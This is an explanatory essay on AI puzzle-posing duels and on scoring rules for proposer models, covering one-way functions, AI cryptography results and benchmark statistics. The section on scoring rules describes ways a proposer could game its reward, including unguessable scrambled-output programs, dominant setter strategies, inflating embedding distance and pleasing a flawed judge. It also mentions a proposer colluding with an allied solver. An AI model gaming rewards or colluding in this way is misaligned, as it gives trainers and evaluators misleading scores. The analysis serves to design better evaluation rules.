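A duel that never saturates needs an endless supply of puzzles that are hard for the solver but whose answers the proposer knows. Factoring suggests that such puzzles exist. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for almost all inputs. Multiplying large primes may be an example. If $f$ is a one-way function, a proposer can choose a secret $x$, compute $y = f(x)$, and ask for any input that gives $y$, while already having $x$ as an answer.

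Whether one-way functions exist is an open question. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, describes five possible worlds through a well-known story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. When a teacher asked Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, the young Gauss found the answer almost at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse has to show the class an answer afterwards, so he needs problems whose solutions are easy to check. These are the problems in the complexity class NP, which programming puzzles can also express.

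In Algorithmica, P equals NP, which means a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Gauss can turn Grouse's method of checking an answer into a method of finding one, so Grouse never stumps him, and a duel in this world would end with every puzzle solved.

In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. Duels could still separate models here, but the results would depend heavily on how much time the proposers had.

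In Pessiland, it is easy to find hard problems, but not to find them together with their solutions. Grouse can stump Gauss, but Grouse can't solve the problem either, so he has no answer to show the class. If a procedure used random numbers to produce a problem and its solution, Gauss could work backwards from the problem to random numbers that would produce it, because Pessiland has no one-way functions. He could then run the procedure again with those numbers to get a solution. In a duel, a puzzle hard enough to stump the opponent would usually be invalid, because the proposer couldn't supply a solution.

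In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist. Grouse chooses a secret, computes the function and asks Gauss to reverse it. He finally wins.

In Cryptomania, public-key cryptography is possible as well, so two people can agree on a secret while everyone else listens. Grouse and his favourite student can talk in front of Gauss and choose a problem that they can both solve but Gauss can't.

Impagliazzo thought that the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but warned that this was only because nobody had found fast ways to solve a few problems, such as factoring. Quanta Magazine notes that nobody has proved that any function in use is one-way. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which was still an open question in November 2026, according to Fortnow's blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The claim that a harder puzzle is always available is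 therefore a conjecture, though a widely held one.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to set each of $n$ variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis stated that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$.

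Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for $m$ conditions, as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model found.

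This doesn't rule out one-way functions. A function fails to be one-way if a computer can reverse it in polynomial time, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps, and OpenAI's algorithm needs far more steps than that. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent falls to half of $n$ only when $n$, the number of variables, reaches $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method for solving such problems in practice.

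The algorithm also gives no new method for many other problems in NP. We can rewrite the task of reversing a function as a 3-SAT problem, but this usually adds many variables. If a function takes $n^2$ steps to compute on a secret of $n$ bits, the rewritten problem has roughly $n^2$ variables. Solving it with the new algorithm would take longer than trying all $2^n$ secrets.

Finally, the hypothesis was about the hardest cases of 3-SAT, while a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on almost all inputs. Even if the hypothesis had been true, it would not have implied that one-way functions exist, because we could still have lived in Heuristica or Pessiland. Its failure does remove some support for the idea that NP contains very hard problems.

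### Codes as puzzles

AI has made more direct progress against some cryptographic schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic announced attacks found by its Claude Mythos model. Aumasson (2026) explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that one of them weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Another improved on earlier attacks against 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling in AES-128, a standard cipher, but Mythos found no attack on the full cipher.

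Ben-Sasson (2026) reports in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that in late November Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles behind codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break the codes built on it. The public evidence may be incomplete, though. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency.

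Duels could still work if all public-key cryptography were broken, as long as some one-way functions remained. In that scenario, known as Minicrypt, one player could still create problems whose solutions it knows but its opponent can't feasibly find.

Although one-way functions guarantee that a proposer can stump its opponent, they don't guarantee that a duel will show which model is better. If two models know a secure one-way function and can compute it correctly, each can stump the other every time, and all their duels are draws. A much stronger model couldn't solve those puzzles either. To separate the models, a duel needs puzzles that some of them can solve and others can't.

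A proposer could make a code easier to break by shortening the secret, since each bit removed halves the number of possibilities. But if the only way to break the code is to try them all, the result depends on computing power, not insight.

Fortnow's posts suggest that codes may become a larger share of the hard puzzles. He has argued since 2022 that AI is leading to "Optiland", a world with most of the benefits of P equalling NP but cryptography intact. In November 2026 he asked what, apart from breaking codes, people could do if P equalled NP that they can't already do by other means. In Optiland, models would solve most ordinary puzzles, so the ones they couldn't solve would mostly be codes.

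### What relative ratings leave out

A score of 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, measures roughly how often a model answers such questions correctly. GPT-5.5's rating of 1445 in the 18-model tournament is only relative to the other models, so if every model improved equally, the ratings could stay the same. To track progress, the organizers have to keep old models in the pool.

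But a model far weaker than the rest provides little information. If a model loses every duel, the formula has no best rating for it, because a lower number always fits the results slightly better. Likewise, a higher number always fits slightly better for a model that wins every duel. Ratings work best when the pool includes opponents of similar strength.

A rating can also hide what a model is good at. When Henniger and Poesia ran GPT-5.5 at a low reasoning setting, it solved 89% of the valid puzzles it faced, the fifth-best result of the 18. But its rating was only 739, because 66% of the puzzles it wrote were invalid. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 70% but had a rating of 1000.

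Ratings also change with the pool of models and the format. DeepSeek V3.2 was 7 points ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the ten-model tournament but 336 points behind it in the 18-model one. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 grew from 167 points to 445. The new opponents are one possible reason, and chance is another, especially in the smaller tournament.

The expected lead also depends on the length of the duels. If one model stumps its opponent with probability 0.6 and the other does so with probability 0.4, the first has an expected lead of 176 points with five puzzles a side and 211 with seven. The lead grows, even though the models are the same, because the stronger one wins more reliably in a longer duel.

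Henniger and Poesia checked whether models in the pool find it easier to solve puzzles by other models from the same company. They found no sign of this. The estimated advantage was half a percentage point, well within what chance would produce.

### How well duels separate the leading models

Henniger and Poesia's best evidence for the format is that it spreads out the leading models. Ratings in the 18-model tournament run from 135 to 1746, and the top five models span 466 points, or 29% of that range. The same five models span 7% of the range on GPQA Diamond and 16% on Humanity's Last Exam.

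However, other fixed benchmarks do just as well by this measure. In the scores that Henniger and Poesia report, the five models cover 34% of the range on ARC-AGI-2 and 31% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming on real software projects.

The measure also depends on the weakest models. If GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder were removed and the other ratings stayed the same, the top five would cover 43% of the range. Much of the top five's spread comes from GPT-5.4, which is 301 points ahead of GPT-5.5. The other four cover only 10% of the full range.

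Recalculating the ratings from different sets of results is a better test of the order. Henniger and Poesia did this by repeatedly drawing random samples from the duels. GPT-5.4 came first and GPT-5.5 second in 97% of the samples, so the duels separate these two models well. The same three models made up the top three in only 61% of them. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are within 57 points of each other, which is less than the uncertainty in each rating.

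These results cover only the 18 models in the tournament, the best of which scored 77.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Newer models have since come close to the maximum on that benchmark, and nobody knows whether the ratings would separate them too.

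## Does a solver's failure show that a problem was well made?

When we treat a proposer's point in a duel as a sign of creativity, we infer from the opponent's failure that the puzzle was hard, from its difficulty that it was good, and from its quality that the proposer was creative. If each inference were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only about half the time.

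### Stumping an opponent without a good idea

Sometimes a model scores only because its opponent slips. In the 18-model tournament, Gemini 3.1 Pro posed a puzzle whose solution was a quine, a piece of code that evaluates to its own text. The solver could use only ten different characters, and at most 50 in total. Claude Opus 4.8 found the quine Gemini intended, but put it between backticks, which people use to mark code in a chat, instead of quotation marks. Python couldn't read the answer, so Gemini scored. Henniger and Poesia print the round under the title "Solved but Lost". The solver's prompt does mention quotation marks, so Claude made a real mistake, but we can't learn anything about the puzzle from it.

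Heavy arithmetic is a more dependable method, because the models have no calculator and can't run code during a duel. GPT-5.4 stumped Grok 4.20 with six lines of code that required a divisor of a large number. The intended divisor was the 39-digit prime $2^{127} - 1$. The idea wasn't new, since the 2021 collection of programming puzzles already included a factoring puzzle.

The original version of *The Token Games*, from February 2026, has a more elaborate case. GPT-5.2 Pro chose a secret of 12 characters and wrote a puzzle with 13 conditions on it. For one condition, the code scrambles the characters' numbers $a_0, \dots, a_{11}$ into

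$$u_i = \big((a_i + s_i) \bmod 256\big) \oplus \big((7a_{i-1} + 19i) \bmod 256\big)$$

and compares the results with a list. The $s_i$ are constants that anyone can work out from the code, and $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", an operation on the binary digits of two numbers that cancels itself when applied twice. Another condition gives away the first and last characters, "K" and "!".

The rest is routine arithmetic. "K" has the number 75, and $7 \times 75 + 19$ leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 256. The list gives $u_1 = 69$, and $69 \oplus 32 = 101$. Subtracting $s_1 = 50$ leaves 51, which is the number for "3". Nine more steps like this give the whole secret, "K3ySt0n3_42!". Claude Opus 4.5 got four of the 12 characters right. A program of a few lines would have found all 12, so the puzzle was hard mainly because the solver had to do a long calculation by hand without error.

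Proposers also have to do arithmetic by hand, and a mistake can invalidate a puzzle that tests more than arithmetic. In the 18-model tournament, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for whole numbers that satisfy $u^2 - 61v^2 = 1$ with $v$ above $10^{17}$, a version of a challenge that the mathematician Pierre de Fermat set in 1657. The bound on $v$ rules out the smallest solution. Gemini had the right method for finding the next one but made a mistake in a long multiplication. Only the first five digits of its value for $u$ were right, so the puzzle was invalid and GPT-5.5 got the point.

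Long calculations take a lot of thinking, which may partly explain why GPT-5.4 stumped its opponents more often than GPT-5.5. In Henniger and Poesia's cost figures for the 18-model tournament, GPT-5.4 wrote about 22,300 tokens per turn across both roles, and GPT-5.5 wrote about 8,900. At the low reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 wrote only about 1,200, and its proposer win rate fell from 38.2% to 9.5%. A model could also use the extra tokens to find better ideas, so these figures don't show whether long calculations made the difference.

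Letting solvers run code would help to separate problems that need hard ideas from problems that only need long calculations. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MathDuels*, using a similar contest in which language models write mathematics problems for each other. On the hardest set of problems, solvers got 25.0% wrong without code and 21.1% with it, so most of those failures had some cause other than arithmetic. The result may not carry over to programming puzzles, because each puzzle is itself a program that a solver with a computer could run on millions of inputs.

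Opponents fail especially often on puzzles about hashes and ciphers. A hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and people generally assume the good ones are one-way functions. In the 18-model tournament, opponents solved 94% of the valid puzzles about manipulating digits, but only 45% of those about cryptography and 36% of those about HMAC, a method that combines a hash function with a secret key.

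The two best proposers relied heavily on cryptography and hashing. Cryptography was a topic of 50.7% of GPT-5.5's puzzles, and hashing was a topic of 48.3% of GPT-5.4's. The low solve rates for these puzzles partly reflect who wrote them, since these two models might have stumped their opponents on other topics too. But the pattern fits a simple strategy of picking a kind of problem that is hard by design.

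Without code, a proposer can't use strong hash functions freely. GPT-5.5 posed a puzzle in which the solver had to recover a password from the output of a function that applies HMAC more than 8,000 times. GPT-5.5 could hardly have computed that output by hand. It took the output from a test example in an internet specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the example and solved the puzzle.

Other puzzles depend on quirks of Python. One puzzle written by Gemini 3 Flash requires a negative whole number whose Python hash is twice the number. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the only answer, −1, which works because Python reserves −1 as an error code and gives it the hash −2 instead.

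Gemini 3.1 Pro had more success with a puzzle that comes down to `x.isalpha() and eval(x) == x`. The solver has to find a string of letters that returns itself when Python runs it as code. The answer is "x", because the variable that holds the input is called x. GPT-4o's answer began with "validnamehere" and then became nonsense.

The puzzle about −1 mostly tests whether the opponent remembers an obscure fact. A duel rewards that kind of puzzle as much as one like the puzzle about letters, which has a surprise that many programmers would enjoy.

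### What the checks on difficulty establish

How much we can learn about a puzzle from a failure depends on which solver failed. In the 18-model tournament, GPT-4o failed on 79% of the valid puzzles it faced, and GPT-5.4 failed on 1%. Suppose that half of all puzzles are hard, and that a weak solver fails on 95% of the hard ones and 70% of the easy ones. Its failure raises the probability that a puzzle is hard from 50% to only 58%. If a strong solver fails on 10% of the hard puzzles and 0.5% of the easy ones, its failure raises that probability to 95%. Xu and colleagues account for this difference by estimating solver ability and problem difficulty together.

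Henniger and Poesia address this worry well by giving the puzzles from the 18-model tournament to three outside solvers. When the 18 proposers were ranked by the average difficulty of their puzzles for these solvers, the ranking was almost the same as in the duels, with a rank correlation of 0.99. So weak opponents or a run of formatting errors don't explain why the best proposers ranked highly. But this result is about proposers, not individual puzzles. Most proposers had hundreds of valid puzzles, and accidental failures largely cancel out in an average over that many, so the correlation can be near 1 even if opponents failed quite a few puzzles by accident.

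Either the opponent or the proposer, starting again without its notes, solved 95.0% of the 9,231 valid puzzles from the code alone. Opponents solved 7,141 of them during the duels, so the proposers must have solved about 1,630 of the 2,090 puzzles that had stumped an opponent, or 78%. This counts against the suspicion that most winning puzzles just hide a secret that the proposer couldn't have found from the code either.

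The share was only 85.2% for GPT-5.4's puzzles because its opponents failed so often that more of its puzzles depended on the second attempt. When GPT-5.4 tried its own winning puzzles again, it solved about 77% of them, close to the average proposer's rate.

Even without its notes, a model can have an unfair advantage on its own puzzle. In the February version, GPT-5.2 wrote a puzzle around the password "hard-to-guess-42". A model that has thought of such a password once may well think of it again, and would then solve its own puzzle with a guess that no other model would make. A cleaner test would give the puzzles that stumped an opponent to a much stronger model from another company. Models from the same company might share such habits too, but Henniger and Poesia found no sign that models do better on puzzles from their own company.

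Together, these checks show that the best proposers write puzzles that are hard for current models and usually solvable, but they don't test quality or originality. A tedious arithmetic drill with random numbers would pass every check, since the outside solvers would often make mistakes, the proposer could redo the calculation, and no company's models would have an advantage.

### Does difficulty go with quality?

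Competition problem setters have to judge the quality of problems, so we can compare their judgements with the problems' difficulty. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for competitive programming, where contestants write programs that must give the right output on hidden test cases within a time limit.

In initial interviews, eight expert problem setters all said that they often start from an existing problem and change its conditions. The system likewise takes a random problem from the contest site Codeforces and has a language model add, remove or change conditions. The model also writes an efficient solution and a simple but slow one. The system accepts the new problem only if the two programs agree on a large set of test cases, apart from cases where the slow one runs out of time. This filter raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

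Top competitive programmers then rated each problem's quality from 1 to 5, recorded whether they thought the problem was novel, and estimated its difficulty on the Codeforces scale, where 800 is easy and anything above 3,000 is very hard. Only 3.2% of the problems were good enough for the leading international contests.

The new problems were on average 334 points harder than the ones they came from. The gap was 498 points for those the experts judged novel and only 108 for the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a problem rarely becomes much harder without some new idea or a more complex combination of old ones.

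Experts also tended to rate harder problems as better, with a correlation between difficulty and quality as high as 0.60. The increase in difficulty correlated with quality about as strongly. When Zhou and colleagues used a language model's predictions of difficulty instead, the correlation was only about 0.18. In a straight-line fit, difficulty accounts for up to 36% of the variation in quality ratings, and predicted difficulty accounts for about 3%.

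So difficulty is some evidence of quality, and the 0.60 is the more relevant figure for duels, where solvers attempt the puzzles and nobody has to predict how hard they are. But the link is probably weaker in a duel. Some of the correlation is built into the quality scale in Zhou and colleagues' study, because an excellent problem has to be "appropriately challenging". Problems also score lower on that scale if they are too hard for people and lack elegance, or if they depend on obscure knowledge. Many hash puzzles and Python quirks would fit that description.

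The problems were also created differently from those in a duel. Each started from a problem that a person had written, and the language model had no opponent to beat. A proposer in a duel earns points for difficulty, so it has a reason to make problems harder without making them better. A correlation found among problems that nobody tried to make as hard as possible may not hold in a duel.

Asking another model whether a puzzle is good doesn't solve this, at least with the models that Zhou and colleagues tried. Ratings by OpenAI's o3 correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings (0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty). On quality, the experts agreed well with each other (0.71), and o3 agreed just as well with GPT-4o (0.72), so the models shared a standard that differed from the experts'. Newer models may have the same problem. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*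 (2026) reports that experts preferred research questions by human authors, while model judges preferred those by GPT-5.5.

A duel can also penalize a good problem. Zhou and colleagues found that about 4.2% of the generated problems were solvable, but not by the model that had written them. In *MathDuels*, DeepSeek V3.2 posed a sound functional analysis problem but gave the wrong answer, while 15 of the 17 models that attempted it found the right one, $1/\pi$. Xu and colleagues count such a problem with a corrected answer, but limit the credit given to the model that wrote it. Under the rules of *The Token Games*, the problem would be invalid and the solver would get the point.

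### Hard problems made to order

An author that knows where a solver is weak can write hard problems by following a recipe. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (Fu, Heddaya and Tan, 2026) automated the whole process. The researchers gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, each problem in the MATH benchmark five times and kept those it always got wrong. Another language model then guessed which concepts or skills the failures had in common, such as "problems involving modular arithmetic, divisibility, and integer properties". Llama 3.3 itself wrote new problems based on the most accurate guesses. The researchers removed the flawed problems and checked the answers with three stronger models and by hand.

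They tested ten guesses with 20 problems each. Llama 3.3 had scored 77% on the original benchmark. It scored 45% on the new problems about modular arithmetic and divisibility, between 55% and 70% on three other sets, and 90% or more on the remaining six, so most of the guesses led to problems that were easier than the benchmark.

A score of 45% on only 20 problems is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 66%. It is also the lowest of ten scores, so bad luck probably contributed to it. Still, if the true rate had been 77% on every set, the chance of any of the ten scores being this low would have been only about 2%. The method therefore probably finds real weaknesses some of the time.

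It is less clear what the solver's weaknesses are. Fu and colleagues point out that a model may fail on a problem labelled "modular arithmetic" because of its wording, the length of its solution, or another skill it requires. The problem's author doesn't need to know which of these caused the failure. A proposer in a duel could likewise notice which of its earlier puzzles the opponent got wrong and write more of the same kind. These puzzles would score well against that opponent, but another model might solve them easily.

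A model can also write harder problems just by following a different procedure. Xu and colleagues had the four strongest author models in their contest write problems in three ways. When the models wrote a problem directly, solvers got 5.1% wrong. When each model first wrote its own instructions for making a hard problem, the error rate rose to 9.5%. When it also rewrote the finished problem to make it harder, the error rate reached 25.0%. The same four models wrote all the problems, so the fivefold increase came from the procedure rather than from more creative authors. A ranking of proposers could likewise depend on how strongly they are prompted to revise.

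Hard problems made to order can still be useful as exercises, even if no contest would accept them. *MathSmith* (2025) describes a system that takes questions a small model got wrong and writes variants that target the concepts involved. Training on these variants improved the model more than training on the same number of randomly chosen problems, particularly on harder questions. Whether a problem is good therefore depends on its purpose, and in a duel the only specified purpose is to win.

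### From a good problem to a creative author

A proposer may also have remembered a good problem instead of inventing it. In the 18-model tournament, GPT-5.5 gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the data in the first Bitcoin block and asked for the missing number. Finding it by search would mean trying up to 4.3 billion candidates, with two hashes for each. Claude correctly answered 2083236893 because it had memorized the number. Henniger and Poesia use this round to show why recalling material is usually a poor strategy for a proposer, since another model may have memorized the same constant.

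A proposer can also misremember a detail. In another round, GPT-5.5 built a mathematically sound puzzle on an elliptic curve, a structure used in cryptography, but got one digit of a 64-digit constant wrong.

Posing a recalled puzzle becomes a worse strategy as more opponents can recall the answer too. If opponents can solve such a puzzle only by recalling its answer, it beats an original puzzle whenever they are less likely to recall that answer than to solve the original. In the 18-model tournament, opponents solved 77% of all valid puzzles, so a typical proposer does better with a recalled puzzle unless more than about 77% of opponents can recall the answer. For GPT-5.4, the threshold is only about 36%, because opponents solved about that share of its valid puzzles. The incentive to be original is therefore strongest for the models that already pose hard puzzles. It is also stronger when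 the recalled fact is famous, such as the Bitcoin number, than when it is obscure.

Most puzzles are probably neither entirely remembered nor entirely invented. Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly combined known algorithms and tricks within familiar types of problem, and rarely invented a new type that needed original thinking. They see this as a basic difference from human setters. But their system told the model to start from an existing problem and change its conditions, so it had little chance of producing anything else. All eight experts they interviewed often work that way too, and some of them presumably write creative problems.

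Sometimes the new idea comes from the solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro posed another puzzle about quines in the 18-model tournament, this time against GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 invented a quine with a different structure from Gemini's. The answer passed the check, so neither model scored.

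## What scoring rule would reward posing good new problems?

A proposer in a duel scores when its opponent fails to solve the problem, so a model that plays to win has a reason to pose any problem its opponent can't solve. Other contests score problems differently, and each rule encourages a different kind of problem. Some of these rules come from training, where software adjusts a model over many thousands of problems to raise its score. Training exposes a rule's weaknesses faster than a duel does, because a model in a duel is only given the rules in its prompt.

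### Four puzzles under six rules

Suppose there are five solvers, A to E, with A the strongest and E the weakest. A proposer has written four puzzles:

- The easy puzzle, which all five solve.
- The hash puzzle, which asks for a secret string with a given hash. The proposer knows the string, but no solver finds it.
- The trick puzzle, which has a short solution for anyone who sees the idea. Only A and B see it.
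- The trivia puzzle, which depends on an obscure fact that only E happens to have memorized.

Most people would probably call the trick puzzle the best of the four. The table gives each puzzle's score under six rules.

| What the rule rewards | Easy | Hash | Trick | Trivia | Top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stumping one opponent, chosen at random | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Hash |
| A low solve rate, but not zero | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Trivia |
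| The gap between A and E | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Trick |
| Separating all five solvers by ability | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | Trick |
| Distance from earlier puzzles | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Trivia |
| A judge's rating of interest, from 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Trick |

The numbers in the first four rows follow from who solves what. The last two rows depend on the content of the puzzles, so their numbers are invented, assuming that the proposer has posed many hash puzzles before and that the judge has good taste.

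### Rewarding failure

Under the rule Henniger and Poesia use, the hash puzzle is certain to earn a point, because the proposer started from the secret and so has a working solution. The trick puzzle's score depends on the opponent, and it earns nothing against A or B.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a rule that gives no reward for a problem nobody solves. They train a single language model as both proposer and solver. As proposer, the model usually writes a Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. The solver attempts each new task eight times. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

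$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1,\\ 1-\bar{r} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second row of the table applies this formula to the five solvers, treating their answers as five attempts. The hash puzzle now scores zero. But the trivia puzzle scores higher than the trick puzzle, because the formula counts successes without regard to which solvers succeeded.

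Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. In the formula itself, one success in eight earns 0.875 and four successes earn only 0.5. What holds the proposer back is the risk of eight failures. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8,$$

which is highest, at 0.65, when $p$ is about 26%. With 100 attempts per task, the best $p$ would be about 4.5%. So the preference for moderate difficulty comes from the small number of attempts, and measuring the solve rate more precisely would push the proposer towards tasks that the solver almost never gets right.

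A proposer could exploit this rule by writing a program that scrambles its input thousands of times and then prints 0, 1, 2 or 3. The computer finds the output at once, but the solver can only guess, and it is right about a quarter of the time. The expected reward is almost exactly the maximum, and the solver can't learn to do better. Zhao and colleagues ban a list of Python modules, including two that supply hash functions, mainly to keep programs from doing damage, but a proposer can still scramble the input with ordinary arithmetic. In *The Token Games*, the proposer would have to do that arithmetic itself.

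*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) warns of this general problem. A problem setter with enough freedom has a dominant strategy that earns it the best possible reward at the solver's expense. It can also stick to one narrow kind of task until the solver stops learning. The paper suggests limiting the training so that the setter produces varied challenges but never learns the dominant strategy.

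Despite these weaknesses, the rule can produce useful practice material. Zhao and colleagues trained a small open coding model without any tasks written by people, and its average score on mathematics and coding tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. A training problem is valuable if the solver improves by working on it, and a solve rate above 0% and below 100% is an easily computed proxy for that improvement.

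*CompassPlay* (2026) calls one minus the solve rate a common reward for proposers and notes that some systems multiply it by a judge's score. In the example, multiplying by the judge's rating out of five gives the trick puzzle 0.6 and the trivia puzzle 0.32. This order is correct as long as the judge is right. *CompassPlay* itself proposes rewarding the proposer for where a task moves the solver, which is closer to what makes a training problem valuable.

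### Comparing strong and weak solvers

An older idea is to reward problems that one solver can handle and another can't. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had one program build mazes for another to get through. When the builder's only goal was to make the solver fail, it had no reason to leave a path to the exit. So they added a second solver on the builder's side and rewarded the builder for the regret,

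$$\text{regret} = U(\text{second solver}) - U(\text{first solver}),$$

where $U$ is the reward a solver collects in the maze. They named the method PAIRED. An impossible maze gives both solvers nothing, so the regret is zero. The builder does best with a maze that only the second solver can finish. As the first solver learns, such mazes have to become harder.

Solvers also earn more for finishing quickly, so the largest regret comes from the easiest maze that the first solver still fails. *Absolute Zero* has nearly the opposite incentive, since it gives the most reward for the hardest task that the solver ever gets right. A pass-or-fail puzzle has no bonus for speed, so the incentive to keep problems easy would disappear in a duel.

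In the maze experiments, solvers trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials in a labyrinth that a person had designed. Solvers trained against a builder rewarded only for making them fail reached it in 10%, and those trained on random mazes never reached it.

In the worked example, the gap between A and E gives the trick puzzle the top score and penalizes the trivia puzzle. But the result depends on which two solvers are compared. The gap between A and B is zero for all four puzzles, and so is the gap between C and D.

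An alliance between a proposer and a solver is also a risk in a contest, because the proposer could build a puzzle around a password that its ally would also think of.

*Ask-E* (2026) applies the two-solver idea to language models that ask questions. The asker talks with both solvers to find out what they can do, then writes a question. The question counts as calibrated if exactly one solver answers it correctly, regardless of which. If D and E are the solvers, the trivia puzzle is calibrated even though only the weaker solver succeeds.

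Using the whole pool of solvers makes the score less dependent on one pair. Five solvers form ten pairs. The rule adds one point for each pair in which only the stronger solver succeeds, subtracts one for each pair in which only the weaker succeeds, and divides the total by ten. Only A and B solve the trick puzzle, and each is stronger than C, D and E, which gives six points and a score of 0.6. Only E, the weakest solver, solves the trivia puzzle, which gives −0.4. Exam designers use similar statistics to find questions that good students get wrong more often than weak students do.

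With five solvers, a pass-or-fail puzzle can score at most 0.6. A puzzle that only A can solve scores 0.4, so the rule rewards puzzles that about half the pool can solve more than it rewards the hardest ones.

This rule needs an independent ranking of the solvers. If the ranking comes from the same puzzles, a large batch testing one narrow skill can make the models with that skill look strong, and the batch will then appear to separate strong models from weak ones. A long multiplication might score as well as the trick puzzle, because stronger models make fewer slips. The rule rewards problems that are informative about the solvers, which is one kind of value, but such problems can still be dull.

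### Rewarding distance and interest

Rewarding difficulty or separation does not discourage a proposer from repeating itself. A program can measure repetition by converting each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and calculating how far apart the embeddings are. If greater distance earns a higher score, the trivia puzzle in the example scores highest because nothing like it has come up before. A proposer could exploit this rule by choosing odd subjects or giving an old problem a new story.

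A judge can score problems directly for originality and interest. *A self-evolving multi-role collaborative framework with fine-grained difficulty guidance* (2026) uses Gemini 3.0 Pro to score mathematics problems on nine criteria, including correctness, fluency and innovation, and takes the average as its main measure of quality. A problem with full marks on eight criteria and none for innovation would average 89%.

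The larger problem is that the judge's ratings may be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study of competitive programming, o3's ratings of quality and novelty barely correlated with those of human experts. A proposer trained on such ratings would learn to pose problems that the judge rates highly, even if experts would not.

### SKATE: every player questions all the others

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) combines several of these ideas. Each question is a short Python program, and the models have to predict what it prints. Running the program gives the right answer. In each of the game's 50 rounds, every model writes one question, which all the models answer, including the one that wrote it.

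A question has to meet three conditions. Its program must run without an error, the model that wrote the question must supply nine different wrong answers for a multiple-choice test, and the question must differ enough from every question the same model has asked before. Gould and colleagues measure this difference with embeddings and require a distance above 0.336, a threshold they chose after looking at 2,977 questions. A model gets three attempts per round and is told why each rejected attempt failed.

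Multiple-choice results can depend on which options are shown and in what order. Each model therefore answers the same question repeatedly, with the right answer and three of the nine wrong ones in random order, until the standard error of its score falls below 0.05. A model that is right half the time needs about 100 answers.

In the prompt, the models are told that they get a point for a valid question and a point for each question they answer correctly. They are also asked for original, varied and creative puzzles. But these points don't count towards the ranking, which comes from comparing the models' answers. On each question, one model beats another if its share of right answers is at least 0.05 higher. The results are combined using TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate.

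Posing therefore helps a model only indirectly, by creating a question on which it can beat the others. If E poses the trivia puzzle, it beats all four opponents, the best possible result. If A poses the trick puzzle, it beats three and draws with B. A hash puzzle that its author can't solve from the code produces only draws. In effect, SKATE rewards a model for finding a task that only it can do, whether or not anyone else would care about it.

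Six models played the main game. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a rating of 30.7, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 25.7, and Claude Haiku 3.5 came last at 21.7. Gould and colleagues also had the four weaker models write questions on their own, and Sonnet 4 again finished ahead of Sonnet 3.5 on those questions. A weak model can write questions that it can't answer itself but that still separate stronger models, because the computer supplies the answers.

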